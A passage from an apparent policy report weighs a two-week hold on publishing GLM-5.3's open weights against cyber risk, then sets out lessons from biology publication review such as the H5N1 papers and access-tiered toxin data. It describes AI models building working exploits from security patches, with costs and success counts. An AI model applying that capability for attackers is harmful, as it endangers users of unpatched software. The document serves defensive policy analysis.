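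Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later, on 28 August. The two-week hold accounts for about a tenth of that time. Z.ai was still catching up during the other 129 days, so defenders would have had that time even if it had published the weights on the day it launched GLM-5.3.

The last 14 days may still have been more useful to defenders than an average fortnight in the earlier period. From April until August, defenders knew only that someone would probably publish a comparable model at some point. On 14 August they learned which model and roughly when it would arrive, and a deadline makes it easier to persuade a company to postpone other work. The earlier 129 days were also most useful to organisations with access to Mythos Preview, and most organisations didn't have it.

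### What early access achieved

Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. As with Z.ai's total, the company that supplied the model did the counting, and it counted discoveries. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence because it counted repairs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, or about 30 a month.

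Anthropic reports that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks during an earlier project. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148, but that took longer than the two weeks of searching.

Few other software makers could match these results. Mozilla has a full-time security team and a browser that can update itself. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it advises others that they "may need to reprioritize everything else" to do the same. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), it credits the improvement both to more capable models and to its staff getting much better at directing them and filtering out false reports. The staff took a few months to learn this, so a hospital supplier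 that first received GLM-5.3 on 14 August would have spent part of its fortnight working out how to use it.

### When a fix helps the attacker

A security fix protects people who install it, but it also reveals where the flaw was. Attackers have long compared old and new versions of a program to find out what changed. This used to take specialist skill, which gave users some time to update.

AI has shortened that time. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested Mythos Preview on flaws that already had fixes, which many users might not have installed. The model built 8 working attacks on its own from 18 Firefox patches. It built another 8 from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Each of the Windows attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

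Epoch AI's study of 29 October found a similar problem at an earlier stage with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before Mozilla ships the update that lets users install it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A small criminal group could afford that, and no hosting provider could cut off its access to the model.

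Some older precautions now protect less. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but an attacker whose model can work out the flaw from the code change doesn't need the report. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), a page on the security writer's blog that includes readers' comments, contains one account of probes reaching a target within ten minutes of a public fix. This account is anecdotal but fits the experiments.

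Holding back a model's weights gives maintainers time to fix flaws, but each fix they publish is also a clue that attackers can follow with little effort once they have the model. People who have updated by then are safer, while people who haven't may be easier to attack than before. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, since the model can find many of them without clues. But software makers should probably use part of the hold to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, or to keep security fixes out of the public code until the update is ready.

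### Biology

UK AISI cautions that its estimates apply only to cyber capability. Defenders in biology have a much harder problem. Software defenders can use a model that is capable of attacks to find the flaws it would exploit, and sometimes to write the repairs. Early access to a model that can help someone make a pathogen might help defenders work out which threats to worry about, but they would still have to develop vaccines and treatments, test them on people and manufacture them.

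Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, with governments spending heavily and the disease already spreading. Most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. Improving ventilation in public buildings or stockpiling large amounts of protective equipment would take years.

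A few measures are quicker. DNA suppliers that screen their orders could presumably add a newly worrying sequence to their lists within weeks. But defences against most biological risks would take much longer than two weeks, or even than the seven months by which open models trail closed ones. Reviewers can use a short delay to test the model or replace it with a version trained on filtered data. If the model is still dangerous, they have to decide whether to publish it at all, and a slightly longer delay won't make that decision easier.

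### What two weeks can buy

In cyber, the value of a hold depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a fix is ready on the tenth day after defenders first get access. After that, the share of machines without it halves every 5 days for a browser that updates itself, every 30 days for company servers, and every 180 days for factory or hospital equipment. These speeds are invented, but the differences between them are realistic. The table gives the share of machines still without the fix when the weights come out:

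| Time between first access and publication | Browser | Company servers | Factory or hospital equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 57% | 91% | 98% |
| 30 days | 6% | 63% | 93% |
| 143 days | Almost none | 5% | 60% |

The 14-day hold leaves only four days for installation, which protects fewer than half of the browser users and hardly any hospital equipment. Extending it to 30 days protects far more browser users and somewhat more servers. The last row uses the time between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which still leaves most of the slowest machines exposed.

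jyn makes a related point, that frontier models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can and the hard part is deploying the fixes, which might take about a year. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, also expected most of the added danger in the months after April to come from known flaws that people hadn't patched. No developer is likely to hold back open weights for a year while rivals publish. Commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", so governments should concentrate on hardening their systems. That is persuasive about the long run, but hardening takes time, and a hold is one way of getting a little more of it.

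Two weeks is enough to warn software makers, repair some of the worst flaws in well-staffed projects and get the fixes to people whose machines update automatically. It can also be enough for a first assessment by an outside body like CAISI, though in this case the assessment came too late. It isn't enough for volunteers to work through a long list of reports, for hospitals to update their equipment or for a developer to make safeguards that still work once the weights are public. The hold on GLM-5.3 was too short to change the overall risk very much, but it was probably worth having because it did little to hinder defenders. Most of them could keep using existing open models, and some could use GLM-5.3 itself on Z.ai's servers.

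### Data that would settle it

Z.ai could answer much of the question by publishing five dates for each of the 2,436 flaws: when its partners found the flaw, when the maintainer received the report, when a fix became public, when users could install it, and when half of them had. Anthropic could do the same for Glasswing's 10,000. Totals for each type of software would be enough where disclosure would still be dangerous.

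Without waiting for the companies, researchers could set up common programs as they stood on 14 August and on 28 August, then have GLM-5.3 attack both sets with the same budget. If it broke into 100 of the older versions and 60 of the newer ones, the fixes available by publication day would have stopped 40% of the attacks that worked on the older ones. Surveys of which versions people were running would show how many had received that protection. Repeating the test on versions from 30, 60 and 90 days later would show how many more attacks a longer hold could have stopped.

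The harm is harder to measure. Security companies could record when attackers first exploited each flaw and look for a jump after 28 August, especially among flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit and earlier open models can't. Other causes, including stolen access to closed models, could produce the same jump, so data from one release wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. Data from a dozen releases with holds of different lengths might be enough, if developers recorded what they told defenders and when.

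## What publication review in biology achieved

Biologists have argued since the early 2000s about whether to publish findings that could help someone start an epidemic. They call such work dual-use research, because scientists do it for good ends but others could use the results to cause serious harm. As with model weights, nobody can take back a finding once it is published. Governments and journals have tried delaying papers, removing details, requiring a licence and limiting access to approved readers, with very different results.

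### Two papers on bird flu

By late 2011, about 60% of the people known to have caught the H5N1 strain of bird flu had died. Most had caught it from birds. The virus did not spread easily between people, and scientists didn't know whether it could evolve to do so. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both made laboratory versions of the virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads among people.

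The finding was useful to health officials because it showed that wild viruses might become able to start a pandemic and gave laboratories some idea of what to look for in samples from birds. But according to Science News' *Designer Flu*, the full details could also let someone skip years of work in making a virus that spreads.

Fouchier announced the result to hundreds of influenza specialists at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September*. His team later explained in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) that it had described its data there, though not in complete detail, to inform the field and policymakers. The team submitted a paper to *Science* at about the time of the conference. Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*.

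### The advice to remove details

The journals' editors and peer reviewers recognised the danger, and the US government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its expert committee on research that others could misuse. The board had no legal power over either paper (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). According to Science News, it had recommended publishing all six papers it had reviewed before, with minor changes at most.

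This time the members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced the advice on 20 December 2011. In an article the following month, the members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and described the risk of public harm as "of unusually high magnitude". The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints both statements.

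Laboratories that watch for dangerous flu strains needed the missing details, so the government said it was working on a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need. The compromise depended on this system, because without it the laboratories would not get the details either, but the system did not exist when the board gave its advice.

### The research pause and the Geneva meeting

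On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause covered new experiments, while the journals still held the two finished papers and had voluntarily delayed publishing them. The researchers later extended the pause, which lasted a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to look for a practical solution. The group included people involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read full and redacted versions of both papers. They agreed that redaction would not work for these papers, mainly for practical reasons.

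The approved readers would have been spread across many countries with different laws. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, send them the details securely, keep the details confidential and settle who was liable for a leak. The participants didn't think anyone could set this up soon enough for the laboratories that needed the information. They also doubted that redaction would stop the most capable people, because the experiments had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

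Withholding the details also risked offending countries whose help was essential. The viruses used in the experiments had come through a WHO network that collects samples from affected countries. Under an agreement that took effect in May 2011, countries share such viruses and receive some of the benefits in return. A country might reasonably have asked why it should keep sending samples if an American committee could stop its scientists from reading the results.

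Some participants had worked on the studies and had an interest in seeing them published. But their practical objections were sound, and Ken Berns, a member of the US board, later gave the same explanation. He says in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job.

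### The board's reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the viruses they described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that the data could improve monitoring and that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone planning harm, and doubted that the existing monitoring system could make much use of the data soon. All eighteen experts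 had read the same documents, and they had no safe way to find out who was right about what a reader could do with them.

Officials had effectively ruled out redaction before the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, so the vote doesn't show that two thirds of the board thought it was unnecessary. The members had to choose between full publication and none. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that this only "kicked the can down the road", since later findings could raise the same problem.

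NIH rejected Osterholm's charge that it had slanted the meeting's agenda and said it was still working on a secure way to share sensitive research, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Both sides of the board agreed that such a system was badly needed.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. Many officials wanted to block the paper, but their only legal tool was the European rules on exporting goods and knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Those rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that the exemption covered the H5N1 work. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that he at first planned to publish without a licence, risking six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted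 the licence in April 2012, according to a timeline from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021).

Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015 because Erasmus had already received its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeal court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that scientists still had to ask for one.

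The licence was the only binding power that either government used over the papers, and it was poorly suited to the task because it controlled only what left the European Union. Van der Bruggen noted that a Dutch journal could formally have printed the details without a licence, even though they might have spread around the world within minutes. American export controls have a similar gap for published weights.

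The Dutch academy of sciences wanted a permanent commission, better suited to research, that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy objected that neither office was independent.

### Full publication

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. By then, the main result had been public for months. The Malta audience had heard it, newspapers had reported it, and Fouchier had shown some of the data at a public meeting in Washington in February. A much smaller group had seen the complete details, including the journals' reviewers, the board and the participants in Geneva. The board's first advice came too late to hide that the experiment was possible, but it could still have protected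 the details if a system for sharing them had existed.

The dispute delayed the papers by a few months and led the authors to clarify them. It also gave governments a reason to write rules they had been putting off. It is much harder to say whether the dispute made anyone safer. No one has publicly linked an attack to either paper, but that is weak evidence that publication was wise, because the board was worried about a rare event with enormous consequences.

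### Two papers from 2005

The US government had intervened shortly before publication in at least one earlier case than H5N1. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a deliberate poisoning of the milk supply with botulinum toxin, to find out how to prevent one. The health department called their paper a road map for terrorists and asked *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish it. The journal delayed the paper for about a month while the academy's leaders met officials. The leaders concluded that the sensitive information was already public and that the analysis could help protect the food supply, and the journal published the paper in full.

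Later that year, government scientists and their colleagues described how they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Officials asked the newly formed NSABB to review the work shortly before it was due to appear. The board supported full publication, and the authors added a passage about the work's public health benefits and safety precautions.

Both reviews took place when the work was finished and the journals were ready to publish it. Reviewers can by then approve a paper, delay it or remove parts of it, but they can't ask the researchers to choose a safer experiment. In the milk case, they also weighed marginal risk, since withholding the paper would have given little protection if its key information was already available elsewhere.

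### A withheld gene sequence

In 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, which they believed no existing antitoxin worked against. Journals normally expect authors to publish the genetic sequence behind such a finding, but the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the paper and let the researchers withhold the sequence until a treatment was available.

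By 2015, government scientists had shown that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, and the sequence became public. The case is a good model because the researchers withheld one specific item and could say what would make it safe to release. It also shows a drawback of secrecy. The original fear was mistaken, but only laboratories with access to the bacterium or its sequence could do the work to show this. If the researchers had arranged wider access for trusted laboratories at the start, the answer might have come sooner.

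### The horsepox synthesis

A Canadian team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built a horsepox virus from commercially made DNA, partly to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not considered a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which no longer exists outside two official laboratories. Critics said the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Supporters replied that experts already knew this was possible.

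Two leading journals turned the paper down. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. A journal's refusal therefore delayed publication only until another journal accepted the paper, and the main result had been public since 2017. A model developer depends even less on any particular publisher, because it can post the weights on its own website.

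American policy on risky research would not have covered the project, because the team worked in Canada and a private company paid for much of the research.

### Tiered access to data on AI-designed toxins

In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer. They found that the redesigned versions could pass the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an official from the US National Security Council read their workshop paper and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

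Microsoft researchers treated the weakness in screening software as security researchers treat an unknown software flaw. They worked confidentially with suppliers and other partners for ten months to test the software and help fix it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they delayed public disclosure until the fixes were in wide use. The improved software caught almost all of the potentially dangerous designs. Nobody had made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic.

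The researchers then had the same difficulty as the H5N1 authors. *Science* rejected their first submission because they had described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. Their solution was to publish the paper in October 2025 and let a separate organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to the sensitive data and software:

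- A researcher who wants access gives IBBIS a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate.
- IBBIS divides the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, so approval for one tier need not bring access to everything.
- Approved users sign an agreement, including a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything.
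- IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the service permanently. Before the paper appeared, the IBBIS plan had an organisation to run it and settled rules for access, both of which the H5N1 plan lacked in 2012. Its task was also easier, because the DNA suppliers had already received their fixes, whereas public health laboratories around the world were waiting for the flu data.

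The arrangement shows that a leading journal will accept restricted access, but there is less evidence that it works. Microsoft, which helped design the system, doesn't report how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused, or whether any approved user has shared the files. That information would be better evidence of whether the system works than the journal's approval is.

Some researchers want similar controls on data that developers could use to train AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for pathogen data, based on how much each type would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The scheme covers newly created data, which nobody has yet copied. These controls would complement developers' own filtering of training data, because fewer people would have the data to teach a filtered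 model the missing biology.

### From the manuscript to the grant application

The H5N1 experiments had gone through laboratory safety reviews before they began, but the United States had no general policy for deciding whether to do or publish research that might create a pandemic virus. In 2007, the NSABB had proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. During the dispute, it repeated that researchers should identify the risks well before a manuscript is ready.

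The government issued its first policy on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. It covered federally funded research with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, if researchers could reasonably expect one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Funding agencies had to assess the risks and could refuse to fund the research. Epstein notes that the policy would have caught the H5N1 work at the proposal stage.

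In 2013 the health department tightened its conditions for experiments that could make H5N1 spread between mammals. Reviewers above the funding agency had to confirm, among other things, that such a virus could arise in nature and that no safer method would answer the same question. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for a wider group of experiments with influenza and two other kinds of virus. The health department lifted its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review process.

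The definitions improved over time. A list of pathogens misses an experiment that begins with something harmless and makes it dangerous. In 2016 the NSABB recommended judging experiments by what researchers could reasonably expect to create, whatever they started with. Some scientists objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein replies that it would make no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have been done.

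By Epstein's count, the new reviewers examined only four projects in seven years. They approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and refused the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might fall under the policy. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if not, most of the relevant research was escaping review. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports a similar complaint from critics that successive policies never restricted the most dangerous experiments.

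### The 2025 order and its replacement

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the existing policies into one, to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for it, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

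The new policy (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent body must review any project that might become such research before an agency can fund it, and normally has 90 days to do so. Scientists must keep checking their work after it starts. If an experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

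The policy also addresses missing referrals. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the definitions, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers. At that maximum rate, a laboratory that wrongly cleared five projects would have about a 76% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁵). The threat of an audit is credible only if the review body has enough staff to carry out that many.

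The policy leaves publication largely to authors and journals. It suggests that journals "should consider" their own procedures for risky manuscripts, and that editors could review these manuscripts more strictly. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, adds in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the government doesn't intend to impede publication. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of biological AI models, unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor this research.

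The system is still being set up in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension of funding continues until the guidance and the review process are in place.

### Lessons for reviewing weights

Reviewers of the H5N1 research had their best options before the experiments began. An AI developer also has more options before it trains a model. It can filter dangerous material from the training data, plan a smaller version for publication, or decide to offer the full model only through hosted access. The developer should avoid promising to publish the weights before reviewers have seen the model.

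An early review can't replace a late one, because research produces surprises. Van der Bruggen says Fouchier's team was surprised by how well its experiment worked. GLM-5.3's hacking ability similarly surprised Z.ai. The 2026 biology policy reasonably calls for scientists to keep checking as they go. A model developer could do the same by testing versions during training and stopping to reconsider if one crosses a limit the developer set in advance.

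A system for restricted access also has to exist before anyone needs it. When the board recommended redaction in 2012, it assumed that the government could build one afterwards. Without one, the board had to choose between full publication and none. A developer that can host the model during a staged release already has part of such a system. But some researchers will need deeper access than a hosted service gives, and some will be in other countries. Before the review starts, someone has to decide who qualifies, who checks them, who pays and what happens after a leak. Foreign researchers should have a fair chance of access, or their governments will have little reason to respect the restriction.

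Withholding works best when everyone knows what would end it. The biology cases differ greatly in this respect:

| What people withheld | Condition for release | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the H5N1 experiments | None stated | No |
| The botulinum gene sequence | A treatment that works | Yes, with a laboratory test |
| The finding about AI-designed toxins | DNA suppliers have adopted the fixes | Largely, by testing the screening software |
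| The most sensitive data from that study | The risk has fallen | Only if IBBIS publishes a standard |

Z.ai announced a date for GLM-5.3 instead of a condition. A date is easier to announce, but the danger may be unchanged when that date arrives.

The small number of biology reviews also suggests a problem with letting people decide whether their own work needs review. Scientists had to identify their own work as dangerous, which meant extra paperwork and perhaps losing a grant. A developer deciding whether its model needs review has a similar incentive to say no. Biology has far too many projects to audit them all, but only a few companies release very capable open models each year, so a review body could check every borderline case instead of a quarter of them.

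### Where papers and weights differ

A dangerous paper provides instructions that readers must carry out themselves. Fouchier argued that recreating the virus would take highly skilled people, a large team and special facilities. Most readers couldn't use the paper even with every detail published. A model with published weights can do some of the skilled work itself. A person who can't write an attack on a computer network can ask a model to write one, and the model can correct its own mistakes. In that respect, publishing weights is riskier than publishing a paper. The difference is smaller for biological weapons, because someone who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

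Reviewers can run a model before its weights are published, whereas the NSABB could only read the H5N1 papers and argue about what a malicious scientist might do with them. Asking a team to try would have meant making the dangerous virus again. Tampering tests on a model are imperfect, but they give a divided panel some evidence. If reviewers had split 12 to 6 over a model's hacking ability, they could have run more tests before voting.

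Weights are also easier to withhold than experimental findings. The main H5N1 result could be explained in a sentence, which was enough for other experts to learn that the experiment was worth trying. Some of them knew the methods well enough to fill in the rest. Nobody can work out a model's billions of weights from a description of it. A developer can therefore publish its test results, describe the model's abilities and let people use it on a server without giving away the file. Competitors may still build an equally capable model, but they have to train it themselves.

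That competition makes a long delay harder to justify for weights than for most biological findings. The NSABB had reviewed only six papers before the two on H5N1, and could spend months on those. Open models now match the hacking ability of earlier closed models within months, so a review as long as the H5N1 dispute might end after someone else had published a similar model. Reviewers of weights need to work faster and keep checking what is already available.

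The American system for reviewing biology research relies mainly on public funding. Universities depend on federal grants, so the government can impose conditions without a new law. Officials acknowledge that they would need legislation to stop all dangerous privately funded research. The horsepox team was able to work outside the system because its funding was private. Most companies that train powerful AI models also pay for them privately. A government could attach conditions to its contracts or to the use of public supercomputers, but these wouldn't bind a company that needed neither.
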